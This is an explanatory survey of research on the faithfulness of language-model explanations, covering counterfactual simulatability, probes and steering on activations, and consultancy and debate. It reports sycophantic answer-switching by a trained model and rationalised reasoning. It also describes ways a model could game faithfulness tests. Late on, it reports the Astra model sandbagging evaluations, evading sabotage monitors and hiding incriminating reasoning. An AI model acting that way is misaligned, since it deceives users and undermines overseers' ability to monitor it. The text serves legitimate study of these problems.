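Hint experiments can only detect a model's reliance on a cue that someone planted. The reasons a model gives can also be tested directly, by changing the facts it cites. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a job. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet 4.5 cited a combination of low salary, an entry-level position, age and education. Both models then saw a profile of someone with more education who had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2's explanation implied that it would now answer "no", and Sonnet 4.5's implied that it would probably answer "yes" again. Both models answered as their explanations implied.

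This test comes closer to falsifiability than reversed questions or hints do, because an explanation that names the facts that mattered rules out some answers once those facts change. If GPT-5.2 had still predicted a departure and cited the salary this time, its first explanation would have looked wrong, or at least incomplete. Adler's explanation could not fail in this way, because in his theory feelings of inferiority could lead to either act.

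A vague explanation rules out very little. If a model writes that "several factors suggest a risk", a reader can't tell what it would conclude about a different employee. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls a changed question "unsimulatable" when the explanation doesn't let a reader infer the new answer. According to the paper, an explanation should be general, so that it also shows how the model reasons about other questions, and precise, so that readers' predictions match the model's answers.

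### How the test works

Researchers call the property they are testing counterfactual simulatability. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers change the question, and the model answers the new version.
3. A reader, usually another language model, sees the original question and answer and tries to predict the new answer.
4. The reader predicts the new answer again, this time with the explanation.

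The simplest score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. But a reader who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Readers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They gained 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, for a score of 0.347, which means they made about a third fewer errors with the explanations. A score of 1 means that readers with the explanation predict every answer, 0 means that the explanation doesn't help, and a negative score means that readers do better without it.

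The score depends heavily on how the researchers change the question. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* in which a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The reader then has to predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, but the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Random edits can also produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible patient. Mayne and colleagues therefore paired each real record with another real record that differed in at most two features.

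### Results for 18 models

They drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Six involved predicting heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, involved choosing whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Five language models served as readers.

Explanations helped readers predict the answers of all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of the models.

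| Model | Readers' accuracy without explanation | Readers' accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five readers wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
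| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models scored worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models did not reliably score higher. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would score only 77.8%, though that is still far above 35.6%.

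Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. The name is a little too strong, because some of those readers might have predicted wrongly without it.

One of their examples does deserve the name. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. That violates the principle, so all five readers predicted the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but both models spared the women both times, and the stated principle doesn't mention sex.

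Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, averaging a score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so readers would have done better to ignore its explanations. In predictions of income, highly misleading explanations were more likely after changes to a person's education or occupation, but not after changes to race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because complicated judgements are hard to describe, and that few come from attempts to hide social bias. This seems plausible for income, but the crash dilemma is a reason not to assume it for other tasks.

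### When people make the predictions

People gained much less from explanations in Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a study that appeared in January. Its questions need a yes or no and some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Hong and Roth compared follow-up questions written freely by language models with ones based on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Their pragmatic changes included:

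- replacing "all" with "some", as in "Do some birds fly?";
- reversing an assumption, so that a question about the king of France becomes one about a president;
- replacing a key term with a related one;
- adding background facts to the question.

Explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as readers by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The two models also gained the most on different kinds of changes to the question. Because the models could decline to guess, some of the improvement may have come from explanations making them more willing to answer rather than better at predicting.

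Hong and Roth also asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Explanations may therefore leave readers worse off, because they become much more confident while still being wrong more than a third of the time.

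The volunteers' comments help explain this. They did well when the follow-up question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation, but in other cases a persuasive detail misled them. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth note that volunteers sometimes abandoned a correct first guess because of a detail like this.

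Language models are imperfect substitutes for human readers. A language model made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Mayne and colleagues' high scores therefore don't show that a doctor or a manager would learn as much from the same explanations.

### Explanations from another model

An explanation may help readers predict a model's answers for reasons unrelated, or barely related, to how the model reached its first one. It might remind them of relevant facts, or persuade them that the first answer was unlikely to change. Readers in the study by Mayne and colleagues expected too many changes of answer. When a model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected a bias in the readers, but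 almost any confident explanation might have made readers expect fewer changes.

To test whether it mattered which model wrote the explanation, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations helped only in a general way, the replacements should have worked as well as the originals.

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
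|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more in every family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it.

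But another model's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Part of that benefit may come from accurate description, since models that learned from similar text may judge heart patients by similar criteria. Even so, a high score alone is weak evidence that a model has described its own reasons. The difference between its score and another model's is better evidence, and that difference is only 2 to 4 points.

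A June follow-up by Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, supports the same conclusion. They gave a reader the chains of thought of three small models that had answered questions about short passages. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. Much of the benefit came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helps anyone predict how a competent model will answer a question about an Office of Eastern Medicine.

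Readers may also make little use of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models acting as readers can rely on prior knowledge of a task. When the researchers anonymised the task, a trivial explanation that just named the model's answer beat every real explanation method they tried. Mayne and colleagues partly guard against this by showing the reader the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation can't help merely by repeating it.

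### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this general kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, while faithfulness concerns the process that produced the answer. A model might use one part of its network to answer and another to explain, so its explanation could be consistent with its answer without describing how the model reached it. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

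Another difficulty is that a model can pass every consistency test it has been given and still fail on the next changed question. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a policeman who may have to question a suspect for hours before finding an inconsistency in the story.

They also ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five sets of questions, and found that the tests disagreed widely. On one set, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored close to 0% on some tests and close to 100% on others, because it mostly ignored the edits to its input. This shows that the tests don't all measure the same thing, though one of them could still measure faithfulness well.

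Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It then compares the two patterns, scoring 1 if they match and lower the more they differ. This gets closer to the model's workings, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency. A model could rely on the word "smoker" in both its answer and its explanation, and still misdescribe how it used the word.

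Their objection applies to simulatability too, because an explanation can lead to accurate predictions while omitting the real cause. Suppose a model predicts from salary alone whether an employee will leave, but its explanation cites job level. In 90 of 100 changed profiles, salary and job level imply the same answer. A reader who trusts the explanation predicts those 90 correctly and gets the other 10 wrong. If the reader would have been right 70% of the time without the explanation, the normalised gain is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 67%. That is nearly twice the best score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

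Only the 10 unusual profiles can reveal the mistake. Real records contain few entry-level employees with high salaries, so a method limited to realistic changes will seldom test the difference. A researcher could write such profiles deliberately, but this risks creating the artificial cases that Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Changing the question can also miss a bias that stays the same in every version, as reversing the question can. A model biased toward approving drugs may cite mild side effects as its reason for approving one, then reject the drug when the side effects become severe, as a reader would expect, but still be too lenient in every version.

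Mayne and colleagues' main reply is to define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is often what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, and the salary example would do little harm as long as salary and job level stayed correlated. But the definition does not address Parcalabescu and Frank's question about what produced the answer. The advantage of a model's own explanations is a better reply, because it shows that they contain some information specific to that model. Hong and Roth do not claim to measure faithfulness, and they accept that an explanation can help prediction even if it was made up afterwards.

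The objection also does little to weaken the test as a way to refute explanations. If consistency is necessary for faithfulness, an inconsistent explanation can't be fully faithful, whatever happened inside the model. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures can't be the whole reason for its choice if the model reliably stops applying the principle when the question swaps the men and women. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should repeat both questions to rule out chance and check that the swap didn't introduce a new reason that the first explanation had no need to mention.

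### Training models to pass

If developers can score explanations this way, they can also reward models for good ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 models of several sizes. In their main experiments, the original question contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. A reader sees the model's chain of thought for the original question and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the chain to state the hint's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce chains that lead to correct predictions and less likely to produce chains that don't.

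To penalise a model that blames the hint every time, Hase and Potts combine two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, the reader's detection rate for influenced answers rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to hints the models had not seen in training. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less than training.

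In one example, a woman has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user asks whether this was morally unacceptable, suggesting that it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and agreed, without stating that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong and that it would normally answer "yes". It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". The trained model still changes its answer to match the user's opinion, but Hase and Potts aimed only to make it disclose this.

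The method helped far less with ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about a different mineral, where readers' accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, readers who saw only the answers also improved, so the models had become more consistent without giving better explanations. There was no improvement on a fifth set, which mostly tested factual knowledge.

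Training also helped less with hints against an option. It raised the score only from 53% to 57% when a comment in the prompt marked an answer as incorrect, compared with 34% to 72% when the hint favoured an option. Training on either hints or ordinary changes did not improve explanations for the other. These gaps suggest that the models learned to disclose particular kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

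Training on a test can also make passing it less informative. Suppose that, before training, models pass 80% of the time when their stated reasons are the real ones and 20% of the time when they are rationalising. A pass is then 4 times as likely when the reasons are real as when they are not. If training raises these rates to 90% and 75%, a pass is only 1.2 times as likely.

A rationalising model could reach 75% in several ways. It might learn which hints usually sway it and add a sentence such as "without your opinion I would have said yes". That sentence gives the reader the right prediction, even if the moral argument before it had no effect on either answer. The model might also learn what a particular reader finds easy to follow, or change its later answers to match its explanations. Changing its later answers could be an improvement, because the model would then be following its stated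 principles, but it wouldn't show what produced the original answer.

Mayne and colleagues also suggest using their score as a training incentive. A developer who does this will need to test the model on other changes to the questions, which are kept out of training. Hase and Potts's results with hints against an option show why. If they had tested the model only on hints in favour of an option, it would have seemed much more open about its reasons than it was.

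## Reading the answer from a model's internal activations

Reversed questions, hints and changed facts all test a model through what it writes. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. If they can predict the model's answer from those numbers before it has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a defence of that answer.

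### How a probe works

A language model turns each token it reads or writes into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers. The numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to find a pattern in them.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso train a very simple one. They run a model on 500 questions with two possible answers and save its activations at the last token of each prompt, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They average the activations from the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

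*w* = average for "yes" − average for "no".

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of activations. Each of 500 new questions then gets a score for how closely its activations at the colon align with *w*. At the colon, the model has read the question but written none of its reasoning. If questions with high scores tend to get a "yes" later, the activations held information that predicts the answer before the reasoning started. The labels are the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the probe predicts the model's answer, which may not be correct.

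Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Answers that are readable in advance

Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

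| What the model has to judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence contains an anachronism | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Whether an action is socially acceptable | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Whether a conclusion follows from a short puzzle | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

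The probe could almost perfectly read answers to questions such as whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have had an iPhone, which take no long deduction. Answers to the logic puzzles were harder to read. Cox and colleagues attribute this to models working out those answers while they write. That is plausible, but the results for individual models don't fit it well. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on the puzzles by 24 percentage points, far more than any other model's, yet its puzzle answers were the easiest to read in advance.

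These models rarely needed their own reasoning to reach an answer, but contrary reasoning could still change their early answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that implied the wrong answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

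### Why steering is better evidence than decoding

A probe can predict a model's answer from information that has no effect on that answer, so its success alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. For instance, the activations might encode that a sentence mentions a modern gadget. This would predict a "yes" to the question about anachronisms even if the model didn't use it and instead worked out the dates in its reasoning.

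To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. This is called steering. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every token the model wrote, pushing the model toward "yes" when it had correctly answered "no", and toward "no" when it had correctly answered "yes".

A large enough push in any direction will damage a model's reasoning, and a model guessing between two answers will change its answer about half the time. To control for this, the researchers also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* changed more answers in every case, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models, which were less affected by random pushes.

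The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. When steered toward "plausible", one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues emphasise these two patterns, but neither was the most common in a random sample of 200 steered responses classified by a language model. The model found false premises that supported the new answer in 47 responses, true premises that did not support it in 40, and both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow in 108. It judged the other five sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. When the same model classified the responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. So less than a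 quarter of the sample looked like coherent rationalisation, and more than half looked like confusion, which became more common as the steering got stronger.

The researchers also acknowledge a gap in the causal claim. They kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly toward the word "yes" without changing any earlier commitment. The limes example fits that explanation at least as well. Even an experiment that avoided this problem would show only that a push along *w* can change the answer. The model might not rely on *w* without the push.

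Steering may work less well on models trained to reason at length. On GPT-OSS 20B, the same steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) had more success with reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. Their probes could sometimes read the decision before the first token of reasoning, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning often justified the reversed decision.

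### Detecting that a model followed a hint

An early answer does not necessarily reflect a motive. Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for motives more directly by training probes to distinguish motivated responses, where the hint had changed the answer, from aligned ones, where the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

They used responses from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B to hinted questions on academic subjects, school science, common sense and algebra. When the hint was an expert's suggestion or a tag in the prompt, they left out responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", since a reader could easily catch those. Their probes can detect more complicated patterns than a single direction, which helped most when the probes read activations from before the reasoning began.

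For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the whole exchange, including the reasoning, and asked how likely it was that the hint had changed the answer. Probes that read activations before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes that read them after the reasoning ended did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama.

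Before the reasoning begins, cases where the model will resist the hint can't yet be excluded, so a useful early warning has to separate motivated responses from all others. The probes' AUCs on this task ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a probe that wrongly flagged 10% of the other responses would catch 23% of the motivated ones at an AUC of 0.65 and 51% at 0.82, which gives a likelihood ratio between about 2.3 and 5. If one response in five were motivated, between 37% and 56% of the flags would be correct. That might be enough to choose responses for a closer look, but not to conclude that any particular response is motivated.

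Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that activations are a more reliable guide than the written reasoning, but their comparison with GPT-5-nano doesn't quite establish this. They trained their probes on hundreds or thousands of questions with labelled responses from the same model, question set and kind of hint, while they gave GPT-5-nano only a description of the task, with no examples. A classifier trained on the text with the same labels would be a fairer comparison. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different decision. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, its probes had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, no clear improvement on the 0.63 achieved from the text alone. At the end they reached 0.976, but by then the activations may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written.

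We also don't know what the probes detect. In aligned responses, the hinted option will often be the right one, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as correct. This would be a legitimate way to detect that a model followed a hint, but not a general sign of motivated reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that models may process hints toward the right answer differently from misleading ones, and that researchers still need to find out which features the probes rely on.

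### Where the hint goes during the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to read which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% by chance. Accuracy stayed high even when the model hadn't followed the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer.

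They tracked the probe's accuracy through the whole chain of thought in one case, where Qwen answered the academic questions with an expert's suggestion as the hint. In one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to chance (25%) midway through, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer, though the text never mentions the hint.

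The high start is unsurprising because the model has just read the hint. The dip in the middle is harder to interpret, because a model can look back at its prompt at any point and so need not carry the hint in every token's activations. In two much larger models, other researchers' simple probes also did little better than chance at predicting the coming answer from one token at a time, but probes that combined many tokens succeeded. The hint could therefore be influencing the middle of the reasoning even where Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes can't detect it.

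The rise at the end could occur because the model is about to write an option's letter. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how large this kind of effect can be. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and read its activations just before its reasoning first mentioned a wrong one. One probe correctly identified the candidate about to be mentioned in 96.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% for guessing. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right in 22.1% of cases, hardly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing.

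They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but changed its final answer in only 0.5%. They call this experiment exploratory, but it shows that changing what a model is about to write can leave its conclusion unchanged.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's result can't be due only to this effect, since their probes found the hinted option even when the model was about to write a different one. The effect also doesn't always dominate. With Qwen3-8B on academic questions, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, and was often readable before the model had named any option. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't say what reversed the result.

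### A bias that nobody planted

Arcuschin and colleagues studied a bias Llama-3.3-70B already had, a tendency to favor "yes" or "no" depending on the type of comparison. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict how often it answers "yes" to each type of question, then tested the probes on topics left out of training. The best probe used the activations at a colon in the prompt, before the model began reasoning, and explained 67% of the variation between question types.

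This is some evidence that the model leans toward an answer before it starts reasoning, but the researchers call the result preliminary, and it probably overstates the probe's accuracy. They chose the best of many layers and 11 positions in the prompt, and some of the subjects left out of training were closely related to subjects that were included. For example, a probe tested on the longitudes of US ZIP codes could have learned from the longitudes of US cities.

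The probe also predicts an average for a type of question, not the answer to a particular one. Arcuschin and colleagues did not try steering, which they suggest as the next step. If steering against the lean made the model's answers to reversed questions consistent, that would be much better evidence that the lean causes the contradictions.

### When the early answer is knowledge

Someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia has an answer before she gives any reasons. If she then checks an atlas, the check is sound even though it doesn't change her answer. Similarly, a model's early answer can come from recall, and the reasoning that follows can still be sound. Such recall becomes more likely as models get larger and store more facts.

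In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared how soon a probe and another language model reading the text so far could each predict the model's final answer. On academic questions that mostly test recall, the probe was far more accurate from the start. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together, more closely for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. On the recall questions, the answer was readable earlier in DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it.

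When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one option was above 90% throughout. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence also reached 90%, but in an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. At the 38th step, the model identified the version in question and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Stopping the reasoning when the probe's confidence first reached 90% would have produced a wrong answer.

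Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident but writes as if it weren't. They argue that when a model appears to reconsider or backtrack, the doubt is usually real, because these moments were less common in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (20 per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in other responses). But that is still nearly half the rate, so either some of the apparent doubt is performative or the probe misses some real doubt.

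Most of the later reasoning doesn't change the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) similarly shortened reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss, by stopping once a model's answer became stable. But reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged can still be a real check, because most checks find no error. It is a real check if it would have corrected the early answer had that answer been wrong.

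Steering could test this if researchers pushed the model toward a wrong answer only at the end of the prompt, then let it reason without further steering. A model that uses its reasoning as a check should often recover the right answer, while one that rationalises should defend the wrong one. Cox and colleagues kept steering throughout, so their models never had a chance to recover without interference.

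### Motives without labels

Mirtaheri and Belkin could label their training examples only because they had planted the hints in the prompts. A researcher can't remove a preference from the prompt if the model learned it in training, so a probe for that preference would have no labelled examples to learn from.

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested each probe on the kind of hint it had learned from, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on hints would work on other motives. They say researchers need to test whether the results carry over to open-ended tasks and less explicit biases. The models that Howe and Carroll trained to prefer risk or caution would be a good place to start, because each model's preference is known.

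Model size is another limit. The largest model in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments has about 8 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues showed that probes can read early answers in very large models, but did not look for motives.

### What developers said in 2026

Developers also have reasons to look beyond a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decline in how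 well monitors can use the chain of thought "substantial".

OpenAI adds that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. It says it has seen no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought and wants to keep them useful, but says the results show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond chains of thought.

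Some outside experts expect written reasoning to become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text, alarmed several of them. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

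Probes could help if the text becomes less informative, but they require access to a model's activations. Anyone can download the models used in the probing experiments described here, but Astra's users see only its output. They would have to rely on OpenAI, or on auditors it gives access to, to train the probes and report the results.

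## Making a model argue for an assigned side

Users who can't see a model's activations can still assign it a conclusion to argue for and test how much the truth of that conclusion affects the result. In one version, called consultancy, a model acts as a consultant and argues for an assigned answer, which is right in about half of the cases. A judge, either a person or another model, questions the consultant for a few rounds and then accepts or rejects the answer. In another version, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one.

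Consultancy directly measures whether a model can justify opposite conclusions. The experimenter asks the model to write one argument for a claim and another for its denial, then compares how often judges accept each.

### Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers

Suppose a judge accepts the assigned answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, so if we start out 50% confident that the answer is right, the judge's acceptance should raise our confidence to only 57%. A rejection is more informative, since it should lower our confidence to 33%.

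This judge reaches the right verdict 60% of the time. So does a stricter judge who accepts 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but the ratio of the stricter judge's acceptance rates is 2. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the ratio, so we need both acceptance rates.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* to work out both rates. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In each of 448 consultancy sessions, GPT-4o argued either that a claim was true or that it was false, citing sources the researchers had given it. The judges recorded their views before and after each session.

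| Judge's view before the session | Accepted the assigned answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreed with it | 90% (121 of 135) | 81% (73 of 90) | 1.10 |
| Disagreed with it | 75% (62 of 83) | 51% (71 of 140) | 1.47 |
| All sessions | 84% (183 of 218) | 63% (144 of 230) | 1.34 |

Before the sessions, judges agreed with 62% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones. The consultant raised these rates by 22 and 23 percentage points respectively, so it was about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. The judges' accuracy hardly changed, falling from 61.4% to 60.0%.

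GPT-4o's arguments carried some information, because they changed the minds of 75% of the judges who started out wrong and only 51% of those who started out right. But more judges had been right to begin with, so the arguments misled roughly as many as they corrected. Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, mainstream judges changed their minds 61% of the time and sceptics 39%.

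### An opponent who looks for the flaw

A consultant can leave out whatever hurts its case, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not think to ask about it. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out the omission. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to debate each other. The agents take turns making short statements, a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each agent is rewarded for winning.

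"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the objection most likely to defeat the other, so the judge never has to compare everything about the two places.

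The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an opponent should lower the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers much more than for right ones. In the example, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Suppose an opponent exposed half of the wrong answers the judge would have accepted, and talked the judge out of a few right ones. The rates might fall to 75% and 30%, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.33 to 2.5.

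Debaters can also divide a question that is too big for the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong. Bob picks the one he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder questions through debate than by checking one agent's proof.

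The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing pixels to a simple classifier that could see just a few of them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. However, the programs could reveal only real pixels, while a debater using words can make false claims.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises later experiments with language models, which had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Human judges in that study were up to 88% accurate, according to Rahman and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also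 tested questions where the debaters had no private information, and on those questions debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

### People and AI models as judges

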